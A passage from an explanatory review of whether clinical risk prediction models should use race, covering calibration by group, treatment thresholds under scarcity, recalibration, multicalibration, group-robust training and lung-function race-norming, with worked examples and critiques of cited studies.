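| Nobody referred | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Model with ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |
| Gain from using the model | 7 | 11 | 25 | 55 |

Without ethnicity, the model underestimated risk in the minority groups. The score for Asian participants was 32 lower (interval 16 to 49), so they lost more than half of the benefit they could get from the model. In the units that Coots and colleagues use, the loss is about 47 per 10,000 (32 ÷ 0.58 × 0.85), nearly three times the largest gain they found in any group.

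Only 2.1% of participants were Asian, so the same loss comes to about 0.7 per 10,000 across the whole database. Someone who looked only at this overall figure would conclude, as with the three American models, that ethnicity hardly matters.

The loss is probably so large because some of the predictions were far off. About 6.2% of Asian participants and 2.0% of White participants developed diabetes. With a gap that wide, a model fitted mostly to White participants could predict a risk below 15% for an Asian patient whose real risk is 25%, and whether to treat that patient is not a close decision.

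The gap in scores between two groups can narrow even when both are worse off. Using the model with ethnicity narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants by 48. Referring a random 5% of all participants also narrowed it, by 25, but left both groups worse off than referring nobody, because most people referred didn't need the programme.

These results depend on a sample of about 10,000 Asian participants and on diagnoses being equally complete in every group, which the researchers did not test.

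### When there are too few treatments

Suppose the clinic in the two-group example can treat only 200 people. The race-blind model estimates the same 12% risk for all 300 people with high blood pressure, so the clinic has to choose 200 of them at random. With the race-aware model, it would first treat the 100 in group B, whose risk is 16%, and then 100 of the 200 in group A, whose risk is 10%.

| | Race-blind | Race-aware |
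|---|---|---|
| People treated in group A | 133 | 100 |
| People treated in group B | 67 | 100 |
| Expected cases among those treated in group A | 13.3 | 10 |
| Expected cases among those treated in group B | 10.7 | 16 |
| All expected cases among those treated | 24 | 26 |

Group B's share of the treatments rises from a third to a half, and the clinic treats two more people who would have had a heart attack or stroke. At a threshold of 7%, that is a gain of 2 units, compared with 1 when treatment was unlimited. The gain is larger when treatment is scarce because the people competing for the last places all have risks well above 7%, so those who miss out lose a real benefit.

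Adding race to the model helps group B and leaves group A's care unchanged when there are enough treatments for everyone. But if only 200 treatments are available, 33 people in group A lose one they would have benefited from.

Coots and colleagues also modeled a shortage of statins, in which only people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of their sample, could have the drug. Adding race then raised Black patients' net benefit by about 80 per 10,000, from a base of 533. The gain per patient is larger in a shortage because someone with a 12% risk is 4.5 percentage points above the 7.5% threshold. For breast cancer, adding race made little difference even in a shortage.

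The figure of 80 is probably too high an estimate of the effect of rationing. The researchers used a 12% cut-off for both models instead of holding the number of treatments constant. Race-aware predictions are more spread out, so more people may have exceeded the cut-off, and some of the gain could come from treating more patients. The figure also leaves out losses among patients in other groups who fell below 12%.

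When places are limited, a health service can also set a lower risk threshold for a group in greater need. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this choice for lung cancer screening, grouping people by neighbourhood deprivation instead of ethnicity. Their models flagged just under 5% of people at the recommended threshold of 1.5%. They assumed there were scans for only 3% of people and tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else.

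The thresholds most favourable to the deprived group raised its score by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall score by 0.8, compared with the thresholds that produced the most benefit overall. The other four-fifths of people would therefore lose about 2 per 10,000 on average. Whether this trade-off is fair is an ethical question, but the researchers note that a health service could avoid the trade-off by paying for more scans.

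### Cut-offs in existing calculators

*Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) shows how the effects of one score can vary with the guideline it is used with. The researchers applied three calculators, none of which uses race, to patient records from Stanford's hospitals. They then counted deaths or strokes among patients whose scores were too low for treatment or low enough for early discharge.

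The CHA₂DS₂-VASc calculator gives points for stroke risk factors in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Under a 2014 guideline, doctors offered blood thinners to patients with at least 2 points. Among patients below that cut-off, Hispanic patients had the highest stroke rate of any racial group, at 3.30%, even though the calculator ranked Hispanic patients more accurately than any other group. This happened because the calculator was poorly calibrated at 1 point, where Hispanic patients had slightly more strokes than Hispanic patients with other scores.

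A newer guideline raised the treatment cut-off for women to 3 points. The stroke rate among untreated Hispanic patients then fell to 1.78%, the lowest of any group, and the paper says that the disparity vanished. But the new guideline treats no one whom the old one left untreated, so the number of strokes among untreated patients can't have fallen. The rate fell because women with 2 points, who had strokes less often, joined the untreated group.

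This is a general weakness of comparing event rates among untreated patients. In the two-group example, a clinic with a 9% threshold and perfect predictions would not treat people with a 5% risk in group A or people with an 8% risk in group B. The rates would differ even though every decision was right. It is better to check whether the rate in any group is above the threshold, because a rate that high shows that some of the group's untreated patients should have been treated.

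The other two calculators disadvantaged White patients. Clinicians use MELD to help decide who gets a liver transplant. Among patients whose scores were too low to make them likely candidates, White patients had the highest death rate, at 2.42%. Clinicians use sPESI to identify patients with a blood clot in the lung who might go home early. In its lowest-risk category, 12.77% of White patients died within 30 days.

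But the patient numbers were small, and the paper overstates its certainty. For MELD, it reports a death rate of 2.07% for untreated women (interval 0.78% to 3.64%) and 1.21% for untreated men (0.45% to 2.08%), with a P value below 0.001. The large overlap between these intervals suggests that chance could easily explain the difference.

### Groups that may need different thresholds

A threshold expresses a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary procedure. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) makes that judgement explicit for UTICalc, which estimates the risk that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. The calculator recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. That threshold is right if treating one infection is worth 49 unnecessary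 catheterisations (0.98 divided by 0.02).

The researchers listed each possible course of events, such as a missed infection followed by a second visit, and priced it in dollars. To find the values behind the 2% threshold, they then adjusted the formula that turned dollars into harm until a child with that risk did equally well with or without the catheter.

One study compared a version of UTICalc that used race with a later version that replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. The recommendation changed for 77 of 292 children. Among Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one, while among other children 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Average expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

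This fits the pattern that many decisions change but little is at stake in each, but it is weak evidence. The researchers calculated each version's expected utility from its own predictions, so a version that underestimated a child's risk would also underestimate the harm of not testing the child. Recalibrating the predictions made little difference to the result, although the test set was small.

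The calculation also assumes the same harms and benefits for every child. Pfohl and colleagues show that when harms and benefits are the same for everyone and the predictions are calibrated in each group, a single threshold is best for all groups. They tested this for statins in the insurance records of 5.8 million people. Training models to have similar error rates across groups generally produced no more net benefit for any group than ordinary training followed by a suitable threshold.

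If the harms or benefits of treatment differ between groups, the best thresholds differ too. In the statin version of their formula, the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the product of the share of events the drug prevents and the value of preventing one. Suppose a statin prevented 27.5% of events in group A but 20% in group B, with the same side effects. A threshold of 7.5% in group A would then be equivalent to one of 10.3% in group B. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also allow the treatment effect and threshold to differ by group.

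Guidelines already imply different thresholds for some groups. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that recommendations for colorectal cancer screening imply a higher threshold at ages 76 to 85 than at 50 to 75. Older people have less time to benefit from early detection.

Treating racial groups at different levels of predicted risk would require evidence that the benefits or harms of treatment differ between them. A difference in risk isn't enough, because the prediction already accounts for it. Coots and colleagues mention that Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than White women but have a 40% higher death rate from it. Preventing a case might therefore benefit a Black woman more, which would justify offering her preventive drugs at a lower predicted risk, but only if the drugs prevent the kinds of cancer responsible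 for the extra deaths.

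## How can miscalibration be corrected, with and without using race?

A race-blind model is miscalibrated for a group because it gives the same prediction to people whose risks differ. To correct this, a developer has to give the model information that distinguishes those people, either race itself or other data that accounts for the difference. A few methods use race only during model development.

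| Method | Race needed to build it? | Race needed for each new patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | Yes | Yes |
| A separate model for each group | Yes | Yes |
| Recalibration by group | Yes | Yes |
| Richer inputs | No | No |
| Multicalibration | Only if it corrects groups defined by race | Only if it corrects groups defined by race |
| Training that protects the worst-served group | Yes | No |

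Whatever the method, a hospital still needs patients' race to check whether the correction worked.

### Adding race to the model

In the two-group example, adding one weight for group membership corrects the miscalibration. Group B's risk is 1.6 times group A's at either blood pressure, so a model that multiplies risk by 1.6 for members of group B, and by 2 for high blood pressure, gets all four risks right. Fitting the two weights together also corrects the estimated effect of high blood pressure, from 2.2 in the blind model to 2.

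A single weight for race is not enough when another input predicts risk differently in each group, as family history did in Zink and colleagues' colorectal cancer data. The developer can then add an interaction, a weight that applies only to, for example, Black patients with a family history. Giving every input its own weight in every group is the same as fitting separate models.

The evidence on separate models is mixed. Afrose and Song built customised models for different demographic groups to predict outcomes such as cancer survival, and found that they worked better for minority patients. But in the Kaiser Permanente study of colorectal cancer, where the minority groups had few recurrences, interaction terms and separate models did worse than a single adjustment for race.

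Any model that takes race as an input also depends on the clinic's record of each patient's race. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that American administrative databases are more often wrong about race for non-White patients. If a clerk records a member of group B as belonging to group A, the race-aware model gives her a risk of 5% instead of 8%, which is slightly worse than the blind model's 5.43%. Racial categories also change. The US government recently added "Middle Eastern or North African", and a model fitted to the older categories has no weight for it.

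### Recalibrating each group

A hospital that uses somebody else's model may be unable to refit it, but it can adjust the predictions afterwards. The simplest adjustment divides each group's predictions by that group's E/O ratio:

| | Blind prediction | Rescaled by group | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal blood pressure | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5% |
| A, high blood pressure | 12% | 10.6% | 10% |
| B, normal blood pressure | 5.4% | 7.5% | 8% |
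| B, high blood pressure | 12% | 16.5% | 16% |

Both groups now have the right average prediction, so both E/O ratios are exactly 1. But rescaling keeps the blind model's exaggerated effect of blood pressure, so the lower prediction in each group is too low and the higher one is too high. In group B, 100 people whose risk is 8% have a prediction of 7.48%, which rounds to 7.5%, so a clinic with a 7.5% threshold would still withhold treatment from them.

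The more common method takes the equation that measures calibration, *a* + *b* × predicted log odds, and uses its result as the corrected prediction. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, a study of falls, used this method. For group B, an *a* of about 0.15 and a *b* of about 0.91 turn the blind predictions into 8% and 16%. The fit is perfect only because the blind model makes just two different predictions, and *a* and *b* can be chosen to match any two points. In a real model, many different patients share a prediction. If a smoker and a non-smoker in group B both start at 12%, they get the same corrected prediction, even if the smoker's true risk is twice as high.

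The falls study estimated one *a* and one *b* from all 32,410 people and applied them to every subgroup, to avoid fitting chance patterns in small subgroups. That is sensible, but a shared adjustment gives the same correction to everyone with the same prediction, so it can't fix a model that, at that prediction, underestimates risk for one group and overestimates it for another.

*Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* recalibrated four models separately for African migrants, middle-aged people in Soweto and residents of northern Sweden. The E/O ratios and calibration slopes came close to 1 in all three groups. Depending on the model, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was still 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points among the migrants and 0.5 to 2.3 points in Sweden. FINDRISK was the most accurate of the four models in Sweden and the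 least accurate in Soweto, so the choice of model still mattered after recalibration.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving more weight to accuracy near a decision threshold, where errors matter most. In group B, that would mean getting the 8% right and accepting some loss of accuracy in the 16%. The hospital would have to recalibrate again whenever a guideline moved the threshold, as the American statin guideline did in 2026.

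### Inputs that could replace race

If a developer can measure the missing cause, as with the column for busy roads, the model no longer needs race.

Adding social measures to risk models has had uneven results. In the diabetes data of Coots and colleagues, miscalibration remained after ten inputs were added, including income and insurance. Adding neighbourhood deprivation to PREVENT barely changed its underestimate of risk for young Black adults. One likely reason for these weak results is that a deprivation index describes a neighbourhood, so rich and poor neighbours get the same value. But Were and colleagues cite a model of death in hospital that predicted better for Black patients once it included location, income, wealth, language and education. According to *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, the British QRISK family of heart-risk models uses deprivation alongside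 ethnicity, not as a substitute for it, and its developers check calibration in subgroups.

A better laboratory test is another option. Creatinine comes from muscle, so its level depends partly on a patient's build. Cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also clear, depends less on muscle. I.M. Matters' *Equation for kidney failure risk that excludes race shows better sensitivity, specificity* (2022) quotes an American task force's recommendation that doctors measure cystatin C more often, to allow the use of a race-free equation that combines both substances. The study it reports found that the choice of kidney equation did not affect predictions of kidney failure within two years. Improving one input may therefore do little for a model that has other information about the same disease.

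Zhang, Richter and Hripcsak (2021), in *Assessing the impact of race on glomerular filtration rate prediction*, tried using nearly everything in the record. They had 1,154 White and 406 Black patients at Columbia University's medical centre whose kidney function could be calculated from a 24-hour urine collection. They compared the older standard equation with a regression that could draw on thousands of variables, and ran each with and without race. These are the typical errors (root mean squared error, in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size):

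| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equation, with race | 46.8 | 41.0 |
| Standard equation, race term deleted | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| All record variables, with race | 41.8 | 38.6 |
| All record variables, without race | 42.1 | 38.4 |

The regression without race was more accurate for both groups than either version of the standard equation. Adding race to the regression changed the error by 0.3 or less, while the results varied by about 3 between random splits of the data. So leaving out race did not detectably reduce the model's accuracy once it had the rest of the record.

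The regression also narrowed the difference in error between Black and White patients, from 6.6 to 3.7 when race was left out. In a larger comparison of methods, *Evaluating and Improving the Performance and Racial Fairness of Algorithms* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2024) again found that richer inputs reduced error and that including race made little difference, but this time the gap between the groups did not shrink.

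Neither result shows whether the models were calibrated. Root mean squared error combines consistent errors with random scatter, so a model that consistently underestimates kidney function in one group could have the same root mean squared error as one that doesn't. The errors are also very large for a measurement that doctors compare with a cut-off of 60.

### Models that are blind only in name

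A model with thousands of inputs may not need a race column because the other columns reveal race. Even redacted clinical notes can reveal it, and *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) cites work in which AI recognised patients' racial identity in medical images.

Suppose the records in the two-group example also show which clinic each patient attends. The clinic has no effect on risk, but 90% of group B and 10% of group A attend the one in the east of the city. Among people with normal blood pressure, the east clinic then has 90 patients from group B and 60 from group A. Their combined event rate is 6.8%, and the rate at other clinics is 5.05%. A model that includes the clinic will predict those figures:

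| Normal blood pressure | Patients | True risk | Prediction without clinic | Prediction with clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, east clinic | 60 | 5% | 5.43% | 6.8% |
| A, other clinics | 540 | 5% | 5.43% | 5.05% |
| B, east clinic | 90 | 8% | 5.43% | 6.8% |
| B, other clinics | 10 | 8% | 5.43% | 5.05% |

Group B's average prediction rises from 5.4% to 6.6%, which removes almost half of the error. This improvement comes from inferring race, and predictions are less accurate than before for people whose race is inferred wrongly. Using recorded race would have improved calibration more, and deleting the race column did not keep race out of medical decisions.

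A developer can test whether a model's inputs reveal race by training a second model to predict race from them. If the second model succeeds, the original model could be using race, although it might not be. Some methods alter the inputs until race is hard to recover, but Were and colleagues warn that these methods can destroy important clinical information and reduce accuracy. In the example, hiding race completely would mean hiding blood pressure too.

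### Multicalibration

A model can be calibrated for a racial group and still misestimate the risk of many of its members, for instance by giving all of them the group's average risk. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group on a long list. The groups can overlap, so the list could include women, people over 60, Black patients and Black women over 60.

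More exactly, take a group *S* and all its members with the same prediction *v*. Their average true risk must be within a tolerance *α* of *v*. This has to hold for every prediction, apart from a share *α* of the group that the definition allows the model to get wrong. The procedure for getting there is:

1. Start with any set of predictions. The original version gives everyone 50%, but the predictions of an existing model also work.
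2. Divide the range from 0 to 100% into narrow bands.
3. Pick a group and a band, and find the group's members whose current predictions are in that band. Skip them if there are too few.
4. Compare their average prediction with their observed event rate.
5. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to each of these patients' predictions.
6. Repeat for every group and band until none needs correcting, then give everyone in a band that band's average prediction.

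In the two-group example, the procedure starts from the blind model. The 100 people in group B with a prediction of 5.43% have an event rate of 8%, so the procedure raises their predictions by 2.57 percentage points. Three similar corrections fix the other predictions. Rescaling by group could not do this because it applied one factor to the whole group.

Correcting the predictions for one group can miscalibrate them for another group that overlaps with it, which is why step 6 is necessary. But the corrections can't continue forever. If *m* patients have predictions that are too low by *d* on average, adding *d* to each prediction reduces the total squared distance from their true risks by *m* × *d*². That total is finite and can't fall below zero.

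The finished model is the starting model plus a list of corrections, each applied only to patients who meet a condition, such as being in group B with a current prediction near 5.43%. To apply that correction to a new patient, the clinic must know whether she is in group B, so multicalibration needs race at prediction time if any of its groups are defined by race. A developer can define groups by age, insurance and address instead, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that this avoids singling out people by protected characteristics, which some laws forbid. But the procedure then corrects racial miscalibration only to the extent that those characteristics capture it. With blood pressure as the only other characteristic, the blind model is already multicalibrated, and the procedure would change nothing.

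In the paper's guarantee, the number of patients required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples it. Halving the tolerance has a much larger effect, multiplying the number of patients by about 45. These are worst-case figures, and a real application may need far fewer patients.

The tolerance can be too large when a disease is rare. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, a model could predict 1% for people whose risk is 2%, wrongly placing them below the 1.5% threshold for diabetes screening. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, but the squared error may rise by up to six times the tolerance. With the same tolerance, that is 0.06, nearly as large as the blind model's entire squared error of 0.0676 in the example. For rare diseases, tests on real patients are better evidence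 than this guarantee.

The largest such test is encouraging. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) applied an adapted version of the method to the Pooled Cohort Equations and the FRAX fracture model, each in more than a million patients. The groups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Before correction, both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups. The correction reduced the variance of the groups' average errors by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX. Variance is a squared measure, so the standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%.

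*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* adds that Barda and colleagues measured these gains in patients outside the algorithm's training data, but that all the patients came from Clalit, an Israeli health organisation. Each group also had at least 5,000 members, and many hospitals have no minority group that large. A correction may not last, because medical models often get worse when patients or practices change, as *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) observes. That paper studies multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement under which only the average prediction in each group must be correct. The rescaled predictions of 7.5% and 16.5% would meet it.

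### Training that protects the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all patients, so the largest group counts most. A developer can change this, most simply by giving patients in a smaller group more weight during training, and still leave race out of the finished model. If group A is four times as large as group B, counting each member of B four times makes the model fit as if the groups were the same size. This moves its predictions closer to B's risks and further from A's.

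Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) goes further and minimises the error in the group where it is largest. It has a serious weakness when groups have different event rates. Even a perfect model has some error, because it can't predict which of 100 people with an 8% risk will have the event, and for risks below 50% this unavoidable error grows with the risk. Group B would therefore have the larger squared error even if all its predictions were correct. GroupDRO therefore gives everyone group B's risks, 8% and 16%, which makes group B's predictions correct but group A's 60% too high.

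Real models have more inputs, so the trade-off can be milder. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* (Do, Ranganath and colleagues, January 2026) studied 418,968 American men who had surgery to remove the prostate, of whom 78.5% were White and 13.2% Black. Three neural networks predicted survival from inputs such as age, tumour stage and grade, insurance and neighbourhood income, but not race. The first had ordinary training. The second, Fair DCPH, had a penalty that grew as the groups' average predicted risks moved apart. The third used GroupDRO, with the whole population added as an extra group to protect overall accuracy.

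The table gives the calibration error for each group. This error is the gap between predicted and observed survival, added up over the follow-up period, so lower is better.

| | Ordinary training | Fair DCPH | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Black | 0.518 | 0.468 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.345 |
| Asian | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.413 |
| Other | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.293 |

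GroupDRO cut the error for Black patients by 42% and also lowered it for Hispanic patients and those in the "other" group. It raised the error by 14% for Asian patients and by 2% for White patients. Fair DCPH reduced the error less for Black patients and raised it by 27% for Hispanic patients, 19% for Asian patients and 16% for the "other" group. The paper describes calibration for White and Asian patients as "largely preserved", which is reasonable for White patients but too favorable for Asian patients.

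The ranking of patients by risk changed less. Do and colleagues paired patients in a given group with patients outside it and measured how often the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died sooner. With GroupDRO, this share rose from 67.8% to 69.6% for Black patients and fell from 69.9% to 69.3% for White patients.

The harm done by Fair DCPH is unsurprising, because its penalty pushes towards equal average predictions across groups even though Black patients did die sooner. The penalty is related to the parity penalties that Pfohl and colleagues tested.

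The gains from GroupDRO are large, but the ordinary model it was compared with performed poorly. That model's average squared error was 0.287, which is worse than the score of about 0.25 from giving every patient a 50% chance of survival at all times. Some of the improvement might have come from fixing the ordinary model, without any attention to race. The researchers also tested the models only within one cancer database, and they say that data from other hospitals are needed to find out whether the results generalise.

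These methods can only protect groups that the developer includes. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) likewise used race in its training penalty but not in the model. It covered Black, Asian and non-White Hispanic patients. American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients also have worse kidney health, but it left them out because the data had too few of them.

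### Corrections when the records are biased

Every method in this section fits the recorded outcome, and so reproduces any bias in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address "unfair" data. In the earlier example of missed cases, either multicalibration or recalibration by group would lower group B's predictions from 9% to the recorded 7.2%, further from the true 12%.

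Adding inputs other than race can make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, the number of past appointments helps predict who will get a diagnosis. If people in group B see a doctor less often, a model with that input will give them lower risks, and its measured accuracy will improve even if some of their illnesses are going undiagnosed. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, link such inflated results to bias upstream of the model.

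A developer can at least choose not to correct a model towards figures that look unreliable. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used multicalibration to match its predictions to published death rates, because few individual records were available early in the pandemic. The developers had planned to adjust for age, sex and existing illnesses, but they adjusted only for age and sex after others questioned the quality of the published figures on existing illnesses.

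## Should a difference in outcomes be corrected for or treated as a sign of injustice?

A higher rate of illness in one group can be a reason to treat its members sooner and also evidence of an injustice. People disagree about whether a clinical model should use race to predict the difference. Supporters of using race say patients need accurate estimates whatever the causes of their risk. Critics say a racial difference written into a formula starts to look natural, which gives people less reason to remove the difference.

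### The patient's interest in an accurate estimate

Sharad Goel, who co-wrote the diabetes screening studies, and the economist Charles Manski both start from what is best for the individual patient. A doctor who knows how race relates to risk can always ignore that knowledge, so if she uses it well, her patients should do at least as well on average as they would without it. In 2023 Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani formalized this argument in *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions* and concluded that patients of every race benefit.

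The argument depends on accurate records, because with label bias, a model that better predicts the recorded outcome can be worse at predicting illness. It also assumes that treating one patient doesn't reduce the treatment available to another, and that a race term's only effect is to improve the estimate.

Ladin and colleagues illustrate the principle they call "equal treatment for equal risk" with a model fitted to 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes (blood sugar that is raised but below the diabetic range). Black patients were about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes, and the race-blind version of the model underestimated their risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 31% of those selected using the race-blind model and 51% of those selected using the race-aware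 one. The race-blind model would rank some White patients ahead of Black patients who were more likely to develop diabetes.

Supporters of including race argue that leaving it out is not neutral, because the model then fails to account for whatever unmeasured causes raise Black patients' risk. Doctors already act on family history without fully knowing why it predicts risk, so supporters see no reason to demand a full explanation for race alone.

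The weak point of the argument is that the benefit is often small when treatment is not scarce. Ladin and colleagues accept this, and add that a race-blind model may then often be preferable. When the benefit is small, even a small social harm from using race could outweigh it.

### What a race term might do besides predict

The first harm critics fear is that doctors will mistake race for a biological trait when a calculator lists it beside cholesterol and blood pressure. Ladin and colleagues answer that prediction and causal explanation are separate tasks. A variable's weight in a sound prediction model can even have the opposite sign to its true effect. This is a good answer to a statistician, but Vyas and colleagues were worried about doctors and patients, who may never have heard of the distinction.

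Another fear is that people come to expect the predicted outcome and so help to bring it about, as may have happened with the calculator for vaginal birth. A more accurate calculation doesn't protect against this.

Critics also say that race terms distract from the causes of unequal outcomes. A hospital whose Black patients have poor outcomes may stop investigating why once a formula predicts them. Removing the term doesn't prompt an investigation, though, and it hides the unexplained gap until somebody checks calibration by group. A race-aware model at least shows how large that gap is.

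Another objection is that a single weight for race treats everyone in a group alike, a concern that Ladin and colleagues' panel shared. In the example of the busy roads, adding race made the estimate worse for people in group B who lived on quiet streets. Supporters can reply that every input does this, since a weight for age treats a fit 70-year-old like a frail one. Critics would answer that nobody has ranked people by age the way scientists once ranked them by race, so the same statistical error insults people differently when it involves race.

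Finally, a patient who learns that her race changed her score may trust her doctor less. Ladin and colleagues take this concern seriously because Black Americans already report more distrust of the medical profession, but they know of no direct evidence that including race in a model increases that distrust. The evidence for the other social harms is also thin. Researchers have measured miscalibration in millions of patients but have hardly begun to measure how race terms affect doctors' beliefs, so the social harms could be large or negligible.

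Abdalla and colleagues also regard race correction as a source of bias, but they use four situations to show why deleting race isn't enough. A model may use a measurement already corrected for race, take race as an input, infer race from proxies, or come in a separate version for each race. They find that the obvious fix fails in all four. So even opponents of race correction have reason to check how a model performs in each group after race is removed.

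### Two rules against discrimination

Ladin and colleagues describe two principles that can conflict. Anticlassification forbids using race to decide how to treat people, whatever the purpose. Antisubordination forbids practices that keep a group disadvantaged, and may require decision-makers to use race.

The clinic in the two-group example treats people above a 7% risk, but with its race-blind model it fails to treat 100 people in group B whose risk is 8%. The clinic has followed the anticlassification rule, since everyone with the same blood pressure got the same risk estimate. If group B is already disadvantaged, however, the clinic has broken the antisubordination rule. Switching to the race-aware model would break the first rule and satisfy the second.

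Each side can claim to treat people equally. The race-blind model gives the same score to people with the same readings, while the race-aware model comes closer to giving the same score to people with the same risk.

One argument for anticlassification is that a simple rule doesn't depend on good data or good intentions, both of which the developers of past race corrections thought they had. However, a model can formally comply with the rule and still use address as a proxy for race. The strictest version of the rule also removes the data needed to find a problem. Ladin and colleagues point out that several European countries, including France and the Netherlands, have laws against collecting data on race or ethnicity, which makes disparities harder to study and remedy.

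Antisubordination requires someone to decide which groups count as disadvantaged and what would help them. More care isn't always better, and Ladin and colleagues call it a common error to assume that giving a group more care favours that group. The principle also offers little guidance on a model that overestimates White patients' risk and leads doctors to prescribe them drugs they don't need. A commitment to accuracy would require correcting that error too.

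### What the GUIDE panel agreed

GUIDE, published in 2024, attempts to settle which principle should take priority in which setting. Its 14 experts met online five times between November 2020 and November 2021. They voted anonymously on each proposed statement, discussed the votes, then revised any statement without enough support and voted on it again. A statement passed if at least 75% of those voting agreed with it. The panel started with seven statements and finished with 31. Two focus groups of patients also gave their views during the process.

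The panel rejected a general rule that models should drop race. It also disliked using race, because this encourages doctors to think of illness in racial terms, and would limit it to cases where leaving race out would harm people of colour. To identify those cases, it separated two kinds of decision:

| | Advice to a patient ("non-polar") | Rationing ("polar") |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient wants | The most accurate estimate | A score that brings priority |
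| Example | Whether to have a prostate biopsy after a raised blood test | Who gets a scarce COVID-19 drug |
| When the model may use race | The effect is statistically robust, can change some patients' decisions, and isn't captured by other obtainable information | Mainly when doing so reduces disparities |

If a man's risk estimate is too low, he may forgo a biopsy and miss a cancer, and if it's too high, he may have a painful biopsy for nothing. By contrast, a patient waiting for a scarce drug can only benefit from an overestimate, but another patient then loses out, so an accurate model doesn't settle who should get the drug. The panel therefore wanted developers of models used for rationing to work out how those models would distribute care between racial groups. Where principles of justice conflict, it recommended a fair procedure, with public involvement, openness, and a way to appeal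 and revise decisions.

In both settings, developers should explain why they used race and report performance separately for each racial group, and clinicians should tell patients when a model includes race. Ladin and colleagues note that developers removed race from several well-known equations without always showing how well the new versions were calibrated in each group.

The test in the advice column is less strict than it looks, because including race only has to change "some" decisions. In the breast cancer model, it changed the risk category of many Black women. It changed statin recommendations for only a few people, with a tiny average benefit, but that also meets the test. The two sides disagree about how much improvement is enough to override the objection to classifying people by race, and the panel left that to judgement.

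A decision can move from one column to the other. Whether to have a mammogram is a matter of advice until a region runs short of radiologists and has to ration screening. Ladin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their conclusions reflect one group's values and an American setting. The panel also began from a framework by Paulus and Kent, who were two of its three co-chairs and had already argued that leaving out race could disadvantage minorities. The experts finished voting in 2021, before most of the studies that measured the effects of removing race. GUIDE is a careful statement of what such a panel could agree on, but it shouldn't count as independent evidence for either side.

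### When lower lung function counts as normal

Ladin and colleagues say they don't directly address "race-norming", the use of different standards of normality for different races. The main example is lung function testing, which shows why accuracy about a group's average isn't always desirable.

In a common test, a spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out in one second. A formula gives the expected volume for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and the doctor reads the result as a percentage of that volume. For decades, the formulas gave lower expected volumes for Black patients.

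Suppose a clinic regards a result under 80% of the predicted value as reduced. The race-specific formulas predict 3.0 litres for a White patient and 2.55 litres for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height. A single formula fitted to everyone predicts something in between, say 2.8 litres.

| | Black patient who blows 2.2 litres | White patient who blows 2.35 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Race-specific norms | 86%, normal | 78%, reduced |
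| Single norm | 79%, reduced | 84%, normal |

The lower norm may correctly describe the average Black person without lung disease. But if many of those people grew up breathing polluted air that kept their lungs small, the average includes that damage, and comparing a patient with it hides the damage to her own lungs. A risk model, by contrast, would raise her estimated risk if small lungs or bad air made people ill, and she would be more likely to get help.

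The average lung volumes of Black and White patients can't show whether a lower norm for Black patients is better than a single norm for everyone. A researcher would need to compare breathlessness and death rates among Black and White patients who exhale the same volume. If both are the same across the groups, the lower norm hides illness. If the Black patients are healthier, perhaps because they have shorter trunks for their height and so need smaller lungs, the single norm labels healthy people as ill. Measuring trunk length would then be a better correction than asking about race.

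A result that looks worse can also harm a patient. Ladin and colleagues cite a study of African American patients who needed lung cancer surgery as part of their evidence that removing race may widen disparities. A surgeon who sees 79% instead of 86% may decide that the patient is too frail for the operation. So the change that gets one Black patient treatment for lung disease could prevent another from having a tumour removed. A direct estimate of the patient's risk from the operation would serve the surgeon better than either percentage, and researchers could check its calibration against outcomes.

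### Judging dialysis centres instead of patients

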